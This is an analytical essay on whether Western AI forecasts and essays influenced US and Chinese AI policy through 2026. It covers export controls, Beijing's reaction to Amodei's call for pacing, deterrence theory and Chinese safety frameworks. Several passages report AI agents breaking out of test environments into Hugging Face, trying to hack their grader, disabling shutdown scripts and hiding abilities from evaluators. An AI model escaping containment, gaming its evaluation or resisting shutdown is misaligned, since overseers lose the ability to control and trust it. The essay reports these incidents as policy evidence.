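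He took the technology seriously. The newsletter Faster, Please! quoted him, from the same interview, worrying that people could wake up very soon in a world with no cybersecurity. That worry could have come from the scenario, but it could equally have come from an intelligence briefing or a conversation with a technology executive.

The AI Futures Project was modest about its influence in the weeks after publication. When a critic said that the scenario wrongly expected sensible AI policy from the Trump administration, the team answered that the administration had just turned against letting China buy Nvidia's H20 chips, which suggested that it was "not totally immune" to advice from smart people on AI. The team did not say that the advice had been theirs. By August 2026, the introduction to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* mentioned Vance as one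 of the scenario's millions of readers, but this does not show what he did as a result.

### The Genesis Mission

A year after the Commission's report, the United States started a national AI programme, the Genesis Mission. In the executive order of 24 November 2025 that launched it, President Trump wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and called for a national effort as urgent and ambitious as the Manhattan Project. On their own, these lines could easily suggest that the Commission, and perhaps Aschenbrenner, had got what they wanted.

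The Genesis Mission, however, is meant to speed up science with AI, whereas the Commission wanted the government to pay companies to build AGI before China did. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the programme's aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American research.

The programme also draws more obviously on the administration's earlier policies than on any forecast. In the order's opening passage, Trump cited his earlier executive orders and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's policy paper from July 2025. *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’* (Hendrix, 2025) connected the programme to that plan's promise to build the world's largest and best collection of scientific data for AI. The department that runs the Genesis Mission grew partly out of the Manhattan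 Project, as Trump noted in the order, so its officials hardly needed Aschenbrenner to suggest comparing the two projects.

The forecasts may have made it easier for a president to describe AI in these terms, but none of the order's stated reasons depends on them. Without them, the United States would probably have started much the same programme at about the same time. Beijing could still misread the order. A Chinese official who reads in it about a race and a new Manhattan Project may not notice that the money is going to laboratory science.

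### How Beijing responds to American policy

Within days of the Commission's recommendation, the state-run China Daily (2024) reported on 28 November that the Commission had proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" AI initiative "to vie with China", and the same sentence mentioned its proposal to revoke China's normal trade status. The article mentioned the rivalry near the top, whereas popular Chinese summaries of the forecasts tend to leave it out. *China Daily* publishes in English and largely for foreigners, so the article is better evidence of what Beijing wanted to say than of what worried it. The experts quoted in the article thought the Commission's report made Washington look weak and defensive.

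The chip industry provides evidence of an actual response. In its own chapter, the Commission reported that American and allied export controls, together with China's ambitions in AI, had "spurred" the Chinese chip industry to develop faster and spend more. In March 2023, a few months after the United States imposed its sweeping controls, China's State Council argued that China had to speed up technological self-reliance because of foreign "containment". In May 2024, China's main state-backed chip fund announced that it had raised another $47.5 billion.

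These investments show that the last step of the indirect route can happen, since an American restriction led to more Chinese effort. They do not show how much of that effort was new. The Chinese state had already been investing heavily in chips since 2014, and self-sufficiency in chips is useful for much more than AGI. The controls came before all six forecasts and assessments considered here, so none of the six can have caused the controls.

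Even so, some people who work on AI safety think their colleagues share the blame for the controls. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant called export controls a "declaration of hostility" that was enough to start an arms race and noted how popular the controls were among AI policy specialists. Another had objected to colleagues celebrating the controls as a success for their movement. If these participants are right, policy advice did more to provoke China than any published scenario. An author who never publishes a forecast can still have such influence by talking to officials.

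### The charge that race stories build races

The general worry predates all six texts. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, considered the risks of describing AI development as a race as well as the risks of an actual race. Talk of a race can make caution look like a way to lose, even when no race exists. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the evidence did not support the popular picture of China and the United States racing to superintelligence, and that governments could make the race real by believing in it.

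The journalist Garrison Lovely made the same complaint about the Commission on the day it published its report. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). For *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely went through the 793-page report and found no evidence for Helberg's claim. It mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He also found elementary mistakes, including a reference to OpenAI as "a closed model". Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians justified a military build-up by warning of a Soviet lead in missiles. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

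Lovely did not say that China definitely wasn't racing, and that question has to be settled by evidence on Chinese policy. A reader called Seth objected that the technical mistakes hardly mattered if AGI was close, and that the 2017 Chinese plan Lovely cited was irrelevant to what Beijing privately wanted seven years later. But Seth shared the main fear, because he thought China was probably deciding then whether to race, and that its decision depended largely on what it thought America intended. Lovely's argument doesn't require China to be peaceful, because a rival's announcement is most likely to sway a government that is still undecided.

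Critics have made the same charge against the forecasters as against the Commission. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, where many AI safety researchers started, told Fortune that people there resented Aschenbrenner for promoting a self-fulfilling "race to AGI". A guest on *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, said that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* "hyperstition the race", meaning that they help bring about the race they describe. Aaronson's concern is narrower and easier to support. He told Fortune that, whatever Aschenbrenner believes, people who want to accelerate AI regardless of the consequences will use his essay, and that such people now have influence in Washington.

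*AI 2027* answers this charge in a footnote. It says that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but that "we emphatically are not doing this", and it hopes that what it describes will not happen. There is no good reason to doubt this, and the team has since published a plan for avoiding a race. But critics can object to the scenario without accusing the team of wanting one. Gyges argued that readers take it as a recommendation whatever the intent. Most of the plot concerns a threatening Chinese competitor, and only the American AI ever turns out to be safe, so being careful and beating China look like the same goal. Reboot's *The future is constructed, not predicted* complained that the disclaimer is hidden in a footnote inside an information box. Busy officials will probably remember the race if they remember only one thing from *AI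 2027*.

Aschenbrenner cannot make the same defence, because he wanted to change American policy. Fortune compared his essay to the "Long Telegram" of 1946, in which the diplomat George Kennan warned Washington about the Soviet threat. If the essay helped persuade officials to race, it worked as intended. Its defenders have to argue that the race would have come anyway or that the United States is safer for entering it early.

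There is good evidence that the AI rivalry between the United States and China began too early for any text from 2024 or 2025 to have started it. In May 2017 Google's AlphaGo beat the best Chinese player at Go, which Chinese commentators later called their country's "Sputnik moment". Two months later, the State Council announced that China would aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States imposed its chip controls in 2022.

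The forecast could still have changed what the competition was about. The LessWrong participant who defended *AI 2027* said that policymakers usually treat AI as a normal technology in which the country should lead, like drones. A government that loses such a contest sells less and fights with worse equipment, but it can try again. If the winner of a race to superintelligence can dominate everyone else permanently, a government has far more reason to take risks with safety or to attack a rival's project. The Commission's report contains both views. Its technology chapter discusses AI as one of several fields in which the two countries compete, alongside batteries, biotechnology and quantum computing, but the report's first recommendation treats AGI as a prize that the United States must win, and the chapter never explains why.

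## How has Beijing answered calls for a lead, a deterrent or a deal?

A Chinese official could find three messages in the American texts. Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 says both that the United States should stay ahead and that the two countries should slow down together. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that each country could sabotage the other's bid for dominance, and *AI 2040* is also about a joint slowdown. As far as the public record shows, the Chinese government has responded only to Amodei's essay, and its response was vaguer than most news reports suggested.

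### A slowdown and a wider lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued for slowing down partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and partly because of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

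Under Amodei's plan, companies would keep training models but take longer to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. He was more tentative about China, writing that democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible" while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance. According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), he told CBS that the United States and China should at a minimum agree not to develop biological weapons with AI.

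His measures against China were more specific. He wanted Washington to end sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling, Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted his prediction that these measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Elsewhere in the essay he made the more modest claim that pacing need not sacrifice the American lead.

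Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that the essay was contradictory, since Amodei admitted that global pacing would need China's cooperation while proposing to hold China back. The two positions can be reconciled, because a country that is six months ahead can spend up to six months on safety without falling behind, and a wider lead gives it more time. On this reasoning, export controls make a slowdown possible. But this reassures only people who trust the leading country. To Beijing, the plan looks like a request to limit its pace while it is behind, with no promise that China will ever be allowed to catch up.

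Beijing also already knew of the wish for a lead. In an earlier policy paper, Anthropic had hoped that democracies would secure "a commanding lead by 2028" and so avoid a neck-and-neck race with the Chinese Communist Party.

### Who said what

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay at a regular briefing on Monday 14 September, two days after it appeared. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global AI governance. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he also called on all parties to promote "the open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all".

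According to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Guo was asked about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American national security, so he was responding to the part of the essay about the lead. In the remarks that Xinhua published, he did not name Amodei, reject a slowdown or deny that advanced AI is dangerous. His wording did not rule out an agreement, which was convenient for a government about to discuss AI with Washington. News reports were less careful. The headline of Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) applied the word to Amodei personally, and ChinaTechNews cited the remark as evidence that Xi had rejected a slowdown.

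China's commerce ministry probably did not respond to Amodei's essay. Stan reported that the ministry had called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", and cited this as a case of Beijing treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. But Stan's source, the Global Times article, says the ministry spoke "just days before" the essay appeared, in response to American accusations about distillation by Chinese companies. The ministry was therefore not talking about the essay, unless it made a second statement. Without that quotation, there is little evidence that the Chinese government mistook Amodei for a spokesman for the US government.

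The harshest language came from the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid. *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, says the tabloid's editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI development and shut the country out of global AI governance. The editorial also warned that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control", so the newspaper was willing to invoke the fear that an AI system might escape human control, at least as an argument against export controls. An editorial in a state-backed paper shows what the authorities are content for foreigners to read, but it does not commit a ministry to anything.

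The Global Times also shortened one of Amodei's quotations. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, quoted him as calling China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". The Global Times quoted him as saying only that China had "by far the most advanced AI capabilities". Its readers could easily have thought he ranked China first in the world, rather than first among autocracies.

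That Sunday, a top Chinese security official also published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, Associated Press reported. He had very likely finished it before Amodei's essay came out, rather than writing it in reply, because a senior official's essay takes longer than a day to write and clear.

### Motives

Most of the experts whom the Global Times interviewed attributed the essay to Anthropic's commercial interests. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic faced growing competition from cheap Chinese models that anyone can download, and wanted to protect its advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe that AI will decide the future of civilisation, which raises its valuation. Liu also said that people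 should take the long-term risks seriously, so he doubted Anthropic's motives more than its warnings.

These criticisms were not unique to China. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to obtain rules that protect it, and the Global Times quoted him approvingly. Brosi Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told ChinaTechNews that the essay was "self-serving editorializing" and came conveniently late, just as Chinese models were closing the gap.

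Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, argued that such explanations miss how sincerely some Americans hold their views. Political analysts in Beijing read the same posts and papers as their American counterparts, but they explain American executives' actions by looking at balance sheets and polls. At a conference in Seoul that summer, Zhang told a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years that Amodei believes in liberal democracy, thinks AI will bring enormous national power, and therefore wants democracies to have it first. The man was baffled and asked whether there was really nothing else to it.

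If Zhang is right, a more heartfelt essay would not help. An analyst who thinks beliefs are a cover for interests will ignore the passages about danger and study the export controls and the share offering. An analyst who believes Amodei is sincere may not be reassured either, because someone who sincerely wants China to stay behind is harder to bargain with than someone who wants to sell shares.

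Chinese engineers reacted more angrily than officials did. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a blog post that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. According to Zhang, the post spread widely, most of the comments supported Liu, and a state-owned financial outlet covered it sympathetically. Liu also wrote that he disliked what AI was doing to his craft but had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. Critics of the forecasts fear this kind of reasoning, but Liu was an engineer thinking about his career, and he had joined DeepSeek before the essay was written.

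### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. Cheap talk can inform the listener when both sides want the same thing, as when two drivers tell each other which side of the road they will use. It works badly between rivals. An American company that wanted a mutual slowdown would urge China to slow down, but so would one that planned to keep racing after China had stopped.

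Suppose Beijing puts the chance that a company calling for a slowdown is sincere at one in five. If sincere and insincere companies would both publish the same essay, reading it should leave that estimate at one in five. A costly signal is an action that an insincere sender would find too expensive to copy. If a sincere company would take some such step 80% of the time and an insincere one only 10% of the time, then a rival who sees the step should raise the estimate to

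0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 2/3.

An expensive signal can convince a rival only if the rival can see it and sending it would hurt an insincere sender more than a sincere one.

The Global Times made much the same argument without the theory. If a company truly believed in slowing down, the newspaper said, "its behavior would match". It listed Anthropic's recent purchases of computing power, including a $35 billion deal with Lambda, a $45 billion deal with Nscale and more than $100 billion promised to Amazon over ten years. It added that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion from investors and that the essay had appeared the day after those plans became public.

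Anthropic's purchases of computing power are weak evidence about whether it is sincere. A company that wants everyone to slow down together, but expects to be overtaken if it slows down alone, will keep buying computing power until there is an agreement, and so would an insincere company. The purchases do show that by mid-September Anthropic had given up little for its position.

The essay's promise of embedded evaluators was more demanding. They would have the same kind of access as employees, which a company with something to hide would find inconvenient. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But the evaluators he named, from the research group METR, are American, and Beijing would need some reason to trust their reports. Even a trusted finding that Anthropic was careful would not show whether the United States would treat a weaker China fairly.

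Beijing had most reason to believe what the essay said about chip controls, the part it disliked. The United States had already restricted chip sales to China for years, at real cost to its own chipmakers, whereas no American government had slowed AI development for China's sake. President Trump sharpened the contrast within two days of the essay's publication, writing that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese official comparing Amodei's words with Washington's record would sensibly conclude that the controls were American policy and the slowdown was not.

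### The deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which rests on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason that a state close to superintelligence could soon dominate or disarm all others, so its rivals would sabotage its project first, covertly if possible and otherwise openly. A state that expects this has little to gain from trying to build superintelligence.

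The logic fits in one line. Let *V* be the value of winning superintelligence alone, *C* the cost of trying, and *q* the chance, as the state itself sees it, that rivals will disable the project. Trying is worthwhile only if

(1 − *q*)*V* > *C*.

If *V* is 100 and *C* is 30, a state that estimates *q* at 20% expects a net gain of 50 and goes ahead, while one that estimates it at 80% expects a net loss of 10 and holds back. Only the state's own estimate of *q* affects its decision, so a rival's secret sabotage programme does not deter it, however effective the programme is. The rival can still sabotage the project later, but at the risk of a war that an earlier warning might have prevented.

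Publication can therefore help a country deter its rival, since the rival has to know about the threat, whereas a country trying to get ahead may prefer that its rival hear nothing. The threatening state has to publicise what it would do, and under what circumstances, while hiding how it would do it. Unlike a missile, which still works after its owner has shown it in a parade, a flaw in a data centre's software stops being useful as soon as the target learns of it and fixes it.

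Three private authors cannot make that threat for a government. They can spread the idea, which may raise each side's estimate of *q* a little. But the threat would deter an American bid only if Washington believed that China would attack, and the best evidence of that would come from Beijing. No Chinese official is known to have said publicly that China would sabotage an American superintelligence project. Beijing may be keeping its options open, may think superintelligence too distant to threaten anyone over, or may regard a public threat to attack American data centres as reckless. Any of these could explain its silence, so the silence is not evidence that the deterrent already exists.

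There is little evidence that Chinese experts have debated the idea either, apart from the think-tank discussion that Duff found. The most obvious difficulty, which would worry a Chinese planner as much as an American one, is that a government that expects its successes to be sabotaged may mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and AI systems can malfunction in ways that their developers do not understand. A rival also has to judge when ordinary progress has become a bid for dominance, and two governments that draw that line in different places could each believe that the other had broken the rules.

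### The deal

*AI 2040* was meant to prevent the same confrontation. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that war between great powers came third on the AI Futures Project's list of problems, after loss of control and concentration of power. He asked what China and Russia would think of an American superintelligence that might undermine their governments, assassinate their leaders or start revolutions. The project wants the leading side to give the other less to fear, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would have the frightened side threaten sabotage.

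The plan calls the agreement between Washington and Beijing a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries would approach superintelligence gradually "instead of racing each other in secrecy", Axios reported when the plan launched. Kokotajlo wanted AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work.

Openness matters because a slowdown is hard to see from abroad. A company that releases nothing for six months may have paused, or may be training its best model yet. Publishing its methods, training plans and safety tests would make it easier to tell which. The weights are different because anyone who copies them has the finished model, and that includes terrorists, who are also on Kokotajlo's list.

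Publishing the rest could still do harm. Better training methods are a large part of what a leading company knows, and a rival with enough chips could use them to catch up. Amodei wanted to stop Chinese companies from learning even from the outputs of American models, whereas the AI Futures Project would publish much of what those companies are trying to infer. The leading country would give up some of its advantage by being this open. That would make its openness persuasive, because a government that planned to race would be unlikely to hand over its research first. Openness can show what declared laboratories are doing, but it cannot by itself rule out an undeclared one.

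In the scenario, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 along with other modest reforms, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and nothing seriously changes the race until the United States and China reach a deal. In the Lawfare interview, recorded on 3 August 2026, Kokotajlo called this order of events a possible regret. He now thought that serious domestic regulation should come first, partly because it might be easier to get and partly because a deal with China would be more likely once America had "a good version of it domestically". American hawks say the country can do nothing at home until it knows that China will do the same. Kokotajlo considered that politically unrealistic, since many Americans want regulation whatever China does.

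The idea of costly signals gives him some support. A law that slows American companies hurts the American lead whether or not China responds, so Beijing could take it more seriously than any essay. The hawks can reasonably reply that if the United States is going to regulate its companies anyway, China gets a slower rival without giving anything up and has less reason to offer concessions. If Beijing mainly doubts that Americans would ever accept limits, a domestic law would resolve that doubt, but if it already believes they would, Washington would do better to hold the law back as something to trade.

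No Chinese ministry is known to have responded to *AI 2040*. The plan would require much of both governments, and in September 2026 they were far from meeting its terms. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA, told ChinaTechNews that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue" on the safety of the most advanced models, but that the two sides had yet to agree on basics such as which models to test and how. Beijing could therefore be interested in such a deal without having any opinion of the American nonprofit that proposed one.

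### Tone, policy or speaker

The three cases fit several conclusions equally well, including that Beijing attacks calls for a lead and tolerates calls for a deal.

| | Amodei's essay | *Superintelligence Strategy* | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main message to China | Slow down, and stay behind | Do not try to dominate, and neither will we | Slow down together |
| Authors | Head of a leading AI company | Safety researcher, former head of Google, AI entrepreneur | Nonprofit |
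| Harshest measure discussed | Tighter controls on chips and models | Strikes on data centres | Sabotage and strikes, in a plan the authors reject |
| Known official reply | Foreign Ministry, when asked | None | None |

Neither tone nor the severity of the proposed policy explains much about which papers Beijing answered. *Superintelligence Strategy* discusses bombing data centres and drew no official reply, while Amodei's milder essay drew one. Severity might still matter if Beijing also considers how likely a policy is to happen, since Washington was already enforcing chip controls while nobody was bombing data centres.

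The authors' interests fit the pattern better, since the one with the most money at stake got the most hostile reception. But Amodei had much the same interests in January 2026, when he published *The Adolescence of Technology*. That essay made a similar demand about chips, and Duff recorded a much calmer Chinese response.

Several things had changed by September. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the new essay within hours, and it led the news in the United States. Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September, and Anthropic was about to sell shares. Any of these could have prompted a journalist to ask the Foreign Ministry about the essay. The ministry's briefings consist largely of answers to journalists, so the simplest explanation for its silence on the other two texts is that nobody asked. The ministry probably replied this time because the essay was prominent, and the passages about China's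 lead probably shaped the reply, since the journalist asked about them.

The three texts differ in author, audience, timing and content, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. A better test would be for Amodei to publish the same call for a slowdown in an equally tense week, but leave out the export controls. If the Foreign Ministry still talked about fear-mongering, the export controls would not have been the reason for its reaction.

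## Did Chinese policy change because of Western forecasts?

Regulations, economic plans and speeches by Xi Jinping commit Beijing to more than a spokesperson's remark at a briefing does. Between September 2024 and November 2026, some of them came to resemble the American forecasts. A Chinese standards committee warned about AI that improves itself, and the Communist Party's theory journal wrote of an intelligence explosion that could threaten human survival. Somebody in Beijing had probably read *AI 2027*, but nearly all of these statements have a better-documented explanation than the forecasts' influence.

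### Warnings that predate the forecasts

Chinese officials were talking about losing control of AI before any of the six texts existed. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that countries had to stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse", and that people needed to be able to press a stop button. The same month Zeng Yi, one of the Chinese scientists who later joined Bernie Sanders's panel, warned the Council that AI could cause human extinction. Both statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. MIRI picked statements that show a desire to cooperate, so they are a poor sample of Chinese opinion, but they are good evidence of when these concerns were raised.

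TC260, a standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration, published China's first AI safety framework on 9 September 2024, seven months before *AI 2027* came out. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the committee wrote that it could not rule out future AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control.

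*Situational Awareness* had been out for three months, barely long enough to have influenced the drafters. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which carries the committee's English text, gives the framework's purpose as implementing the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had announced in October 2023, before *Situational Awareness* appeared. People had also worried for decades about machines seeking power. Aschenbrenner added the claims that AGI was near and that the free world had to build it first, and the committee's warning contains neither.

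The drafters could more easily have got the idea from Chinese scientists. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that a growing number of senior academics with close ties to the government began discussing catastrophic risks after 2022. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows three scientists' comments over the years and describes the comments as broadly reasonable but sometimes fuzzy, as if nobody had tested them in debate on LessWrong. If that impression is right, these scientists didn't get their worries from the online community that *AI 2027* came out of.

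### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the plans of 2025

Singer and Sheehan explain Chinese AI policy without reference to forecasts. They argue that China's leaders loosen their control of AI companies when they feel behind in technology and the economy is weak, and tighten it when they feel strong. In late 2022 the leaders had good reason to feel weak, because the United States had just restricted chip sales, growth that year was 3.1%, and ChatGPT showed that Chinese AI had fallen behind. The following April the Cyberspace Administration drafted very strict rules for generative AI, but it had softened them by July, after companies and scholars complained.

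DeepSeek's January 2025 model had the opposite effect. Party leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level meetings, while provincial officials reportedly began screening DeepSeek's investors and some of its staff surrendered their passports. No forecast is known to have changed Chinese policy as clearly as these two products did.

DeepSeek also helps to explain why the Politburo held a study session on AI in late April 2025, about three weeks after *AI 2027* went online. Xi told the session that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges. The timing alone doesn't show that the forecast influenced him, because China's leaders had just discovered that their own companies could compete with the best in the world, which was reason enough to study AI.

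In August 2025 the State Council published a plan for AI+, a programme to spread AI through the economy. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists the plan's six areas as science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and global cooperation. The leadership had already announced AI+ in 2024 and modelled it on the earlier Internet+ campaign, so *AI 2027* can't have inspired it. The plan's contents also don't suggest that the government had read the scenario and believed it. Officials who expected superintelligence within a few years would probably not give so much attention to smart homes and "intelligent teachers".

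In October 2025, the party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) took up AI+ again and called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips. The timing is not evidence that Western forecasts influenced the proposals, because China writes such a plan every five years. Three years of American export controls are enough to explain the emphasis on chips.

TC260's second framework, from September 2025, contains the sentence in Chinese policy most likely to have come from a scenario forecast. The committee now wrote that AI could make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquired resources and sought power. It also added preventing loss of control to its principles. *AI 2027*, whose plot depends on such a leap, had come out five months earlier.

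Even here, there are other possible explanations. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats the framework as a statement of what China's own technical experts and policy advisers think. Wen Gao, who had briefed the Politburo, had co-written a paper in 2021 about an intelligence explosion, and other Chinese experts had been discussing loss of control with foreign colleagues for years. *AI 2027* may have persuaded a drafter to include an idea that Chinese experts already knew, but nobody involved has said so.

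### Released models and escaped agents in 2026

By 2026 Chinese officials had less need of forecasts because they could point to products. Shen (2026) reported in *Mutually assured disruption?* that in June Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company 360, called Anthropic's Mythos model a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. The model gives people a clear reason to compete, even if they have never heard of an intelligence explosion.

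At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and said that AI should always remain under human control. This was the highest-level Chinese statement on the subject so far, but it was close to what Zhang had told the Security Council three years earlier. The escape of OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face in mid-July, probably came too late to shape the speech.

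The break-in prompted a commentary, Zhong's *Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026), which ran on 24 July on the website of *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal. The agents had been looking for material about a security test they were taking, and Zhong compared them to a student who climbs out of the exam room to search the teacher's office for the answers. The foreigners it names are Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who imagined an AI turning the Earth into paper clips; Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of AI escaping control at 10% to 20%; Elon Musk; and Yann LeCun, who represents the sceptics. It does not name Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner or Amodei.

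In a similar incident in August, Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, so Beijing could no longer treat escapes as an American problem.

State Security Minister Chen Yixin published his essay in the Cyberspace Administration's journal on 13 September, the day after Amodei's. It is probably the most revealing of these documents, because Chen runs China's main civilian intelligence service and can get a summary of any foreign text he wants. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), Chen listed six risks, beginning with threats to the party's political security. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability that endangered China's critical infrastructure. The other risks included espionage, American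 technology controls and military uses of AI. Martin's account of the list does not include a superintelligence escaping human control.

Two American models that already existed alarmed Chen. American forecasters might have made him take such models more seriously, but the models' hacking ability was reason enough for alarm. Chen quotes Xi as his authority in the parts that Cowhig translated.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, states that AI has already begun to improve itself recursively and accelerate its own development, and that people need to watch whether this will outrun their ability to predict and control it. This is close to the central claim of *AI 2027*. But the framework's evidence consists of incidents from industry reports, in which models disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, and broke out of a test and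 entered real computer systems to improve their scores. The last of these is recognisably the Hugging Face break-in. Foreign news about dangerous AI was clearly reaching the drafters, though mostly as reports of things that had happened.

A Chinese legal scholar gave much the same explanation on state television. In CCTV News' *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law said that AI had become much more capable since the end of 2025, moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that the third framework therefore paid more attention to agents.

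The passage that most resembles a forecast appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models were showing signs of escaping human constraints, that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion, and that this could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Eleven days later, the journal's website repeated the passage word for word in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), which suggests that the editors stood by it.

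Those few lines summarize the plot of AI 2027, but Gao made the same argument in 2021, and Bostrom made it before him. By 2026, unlike in 2021, models had started escaping, and Qing Yuan's passage begins with those escapes. The rest of the essay is conventional. Qing Yuan quotes Xi, uses World Bank figures to show that a few developed countries hold most of the world's large models and AI start-ups, attacks export controls, and suggests starting international cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. Qing Yuan does not call for a slowdown. The essay may also express the journal's opinion without signalling a change in policy.

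Three days after the *Qiushi* essay, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, added that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decision-making. The post by jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese account is brief and adds little. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, so a second promise about human involvement was a modest step. Until Beijing describes the guardrails itself, the American statements are better evidence about Trump than about Chinese policy.

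### What influence would look like

The simplest proof of influence would be a ministry document that cites a Western forecast. Chinese commentators do cite them. Yu (2026), in *Human Existential Risk and Frontier AI Research*, a column on Sina Finance, discusses the argument in *Situational Awareness* about computing power and algorithms, and repeats its claim that automated researchers could compress a decade of progress into a year. Yu predicts AGI before 2030, a more cautious date than Aschenbrenner's. Official documents rarely have many citations, so the absence of a citation is weak evidence against influence. It is somewhat stronger evidence in the case of *Qiushi*, because Zhong named other foreigners there.

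Testimony from a drafter would be better still. Sheehan got this kind of evidence for the rules on delivery apps, when advisers told him which magazine article had prompted the rules. Xinhua's *"AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0" Released* (2026) names two of the bodies that helped write the third framework, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology support centre. Someone at one of them may remember why a warning about recursive self-improvement went into the preface.

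Borrowed phrases are easy to spot in Chinese official writing. In his July speech, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Almost the same sentence appears in Zhong's commentary a week later, in the third framework and in Qing Yuan's essay. No similar borrowing links these documents to a forecast.

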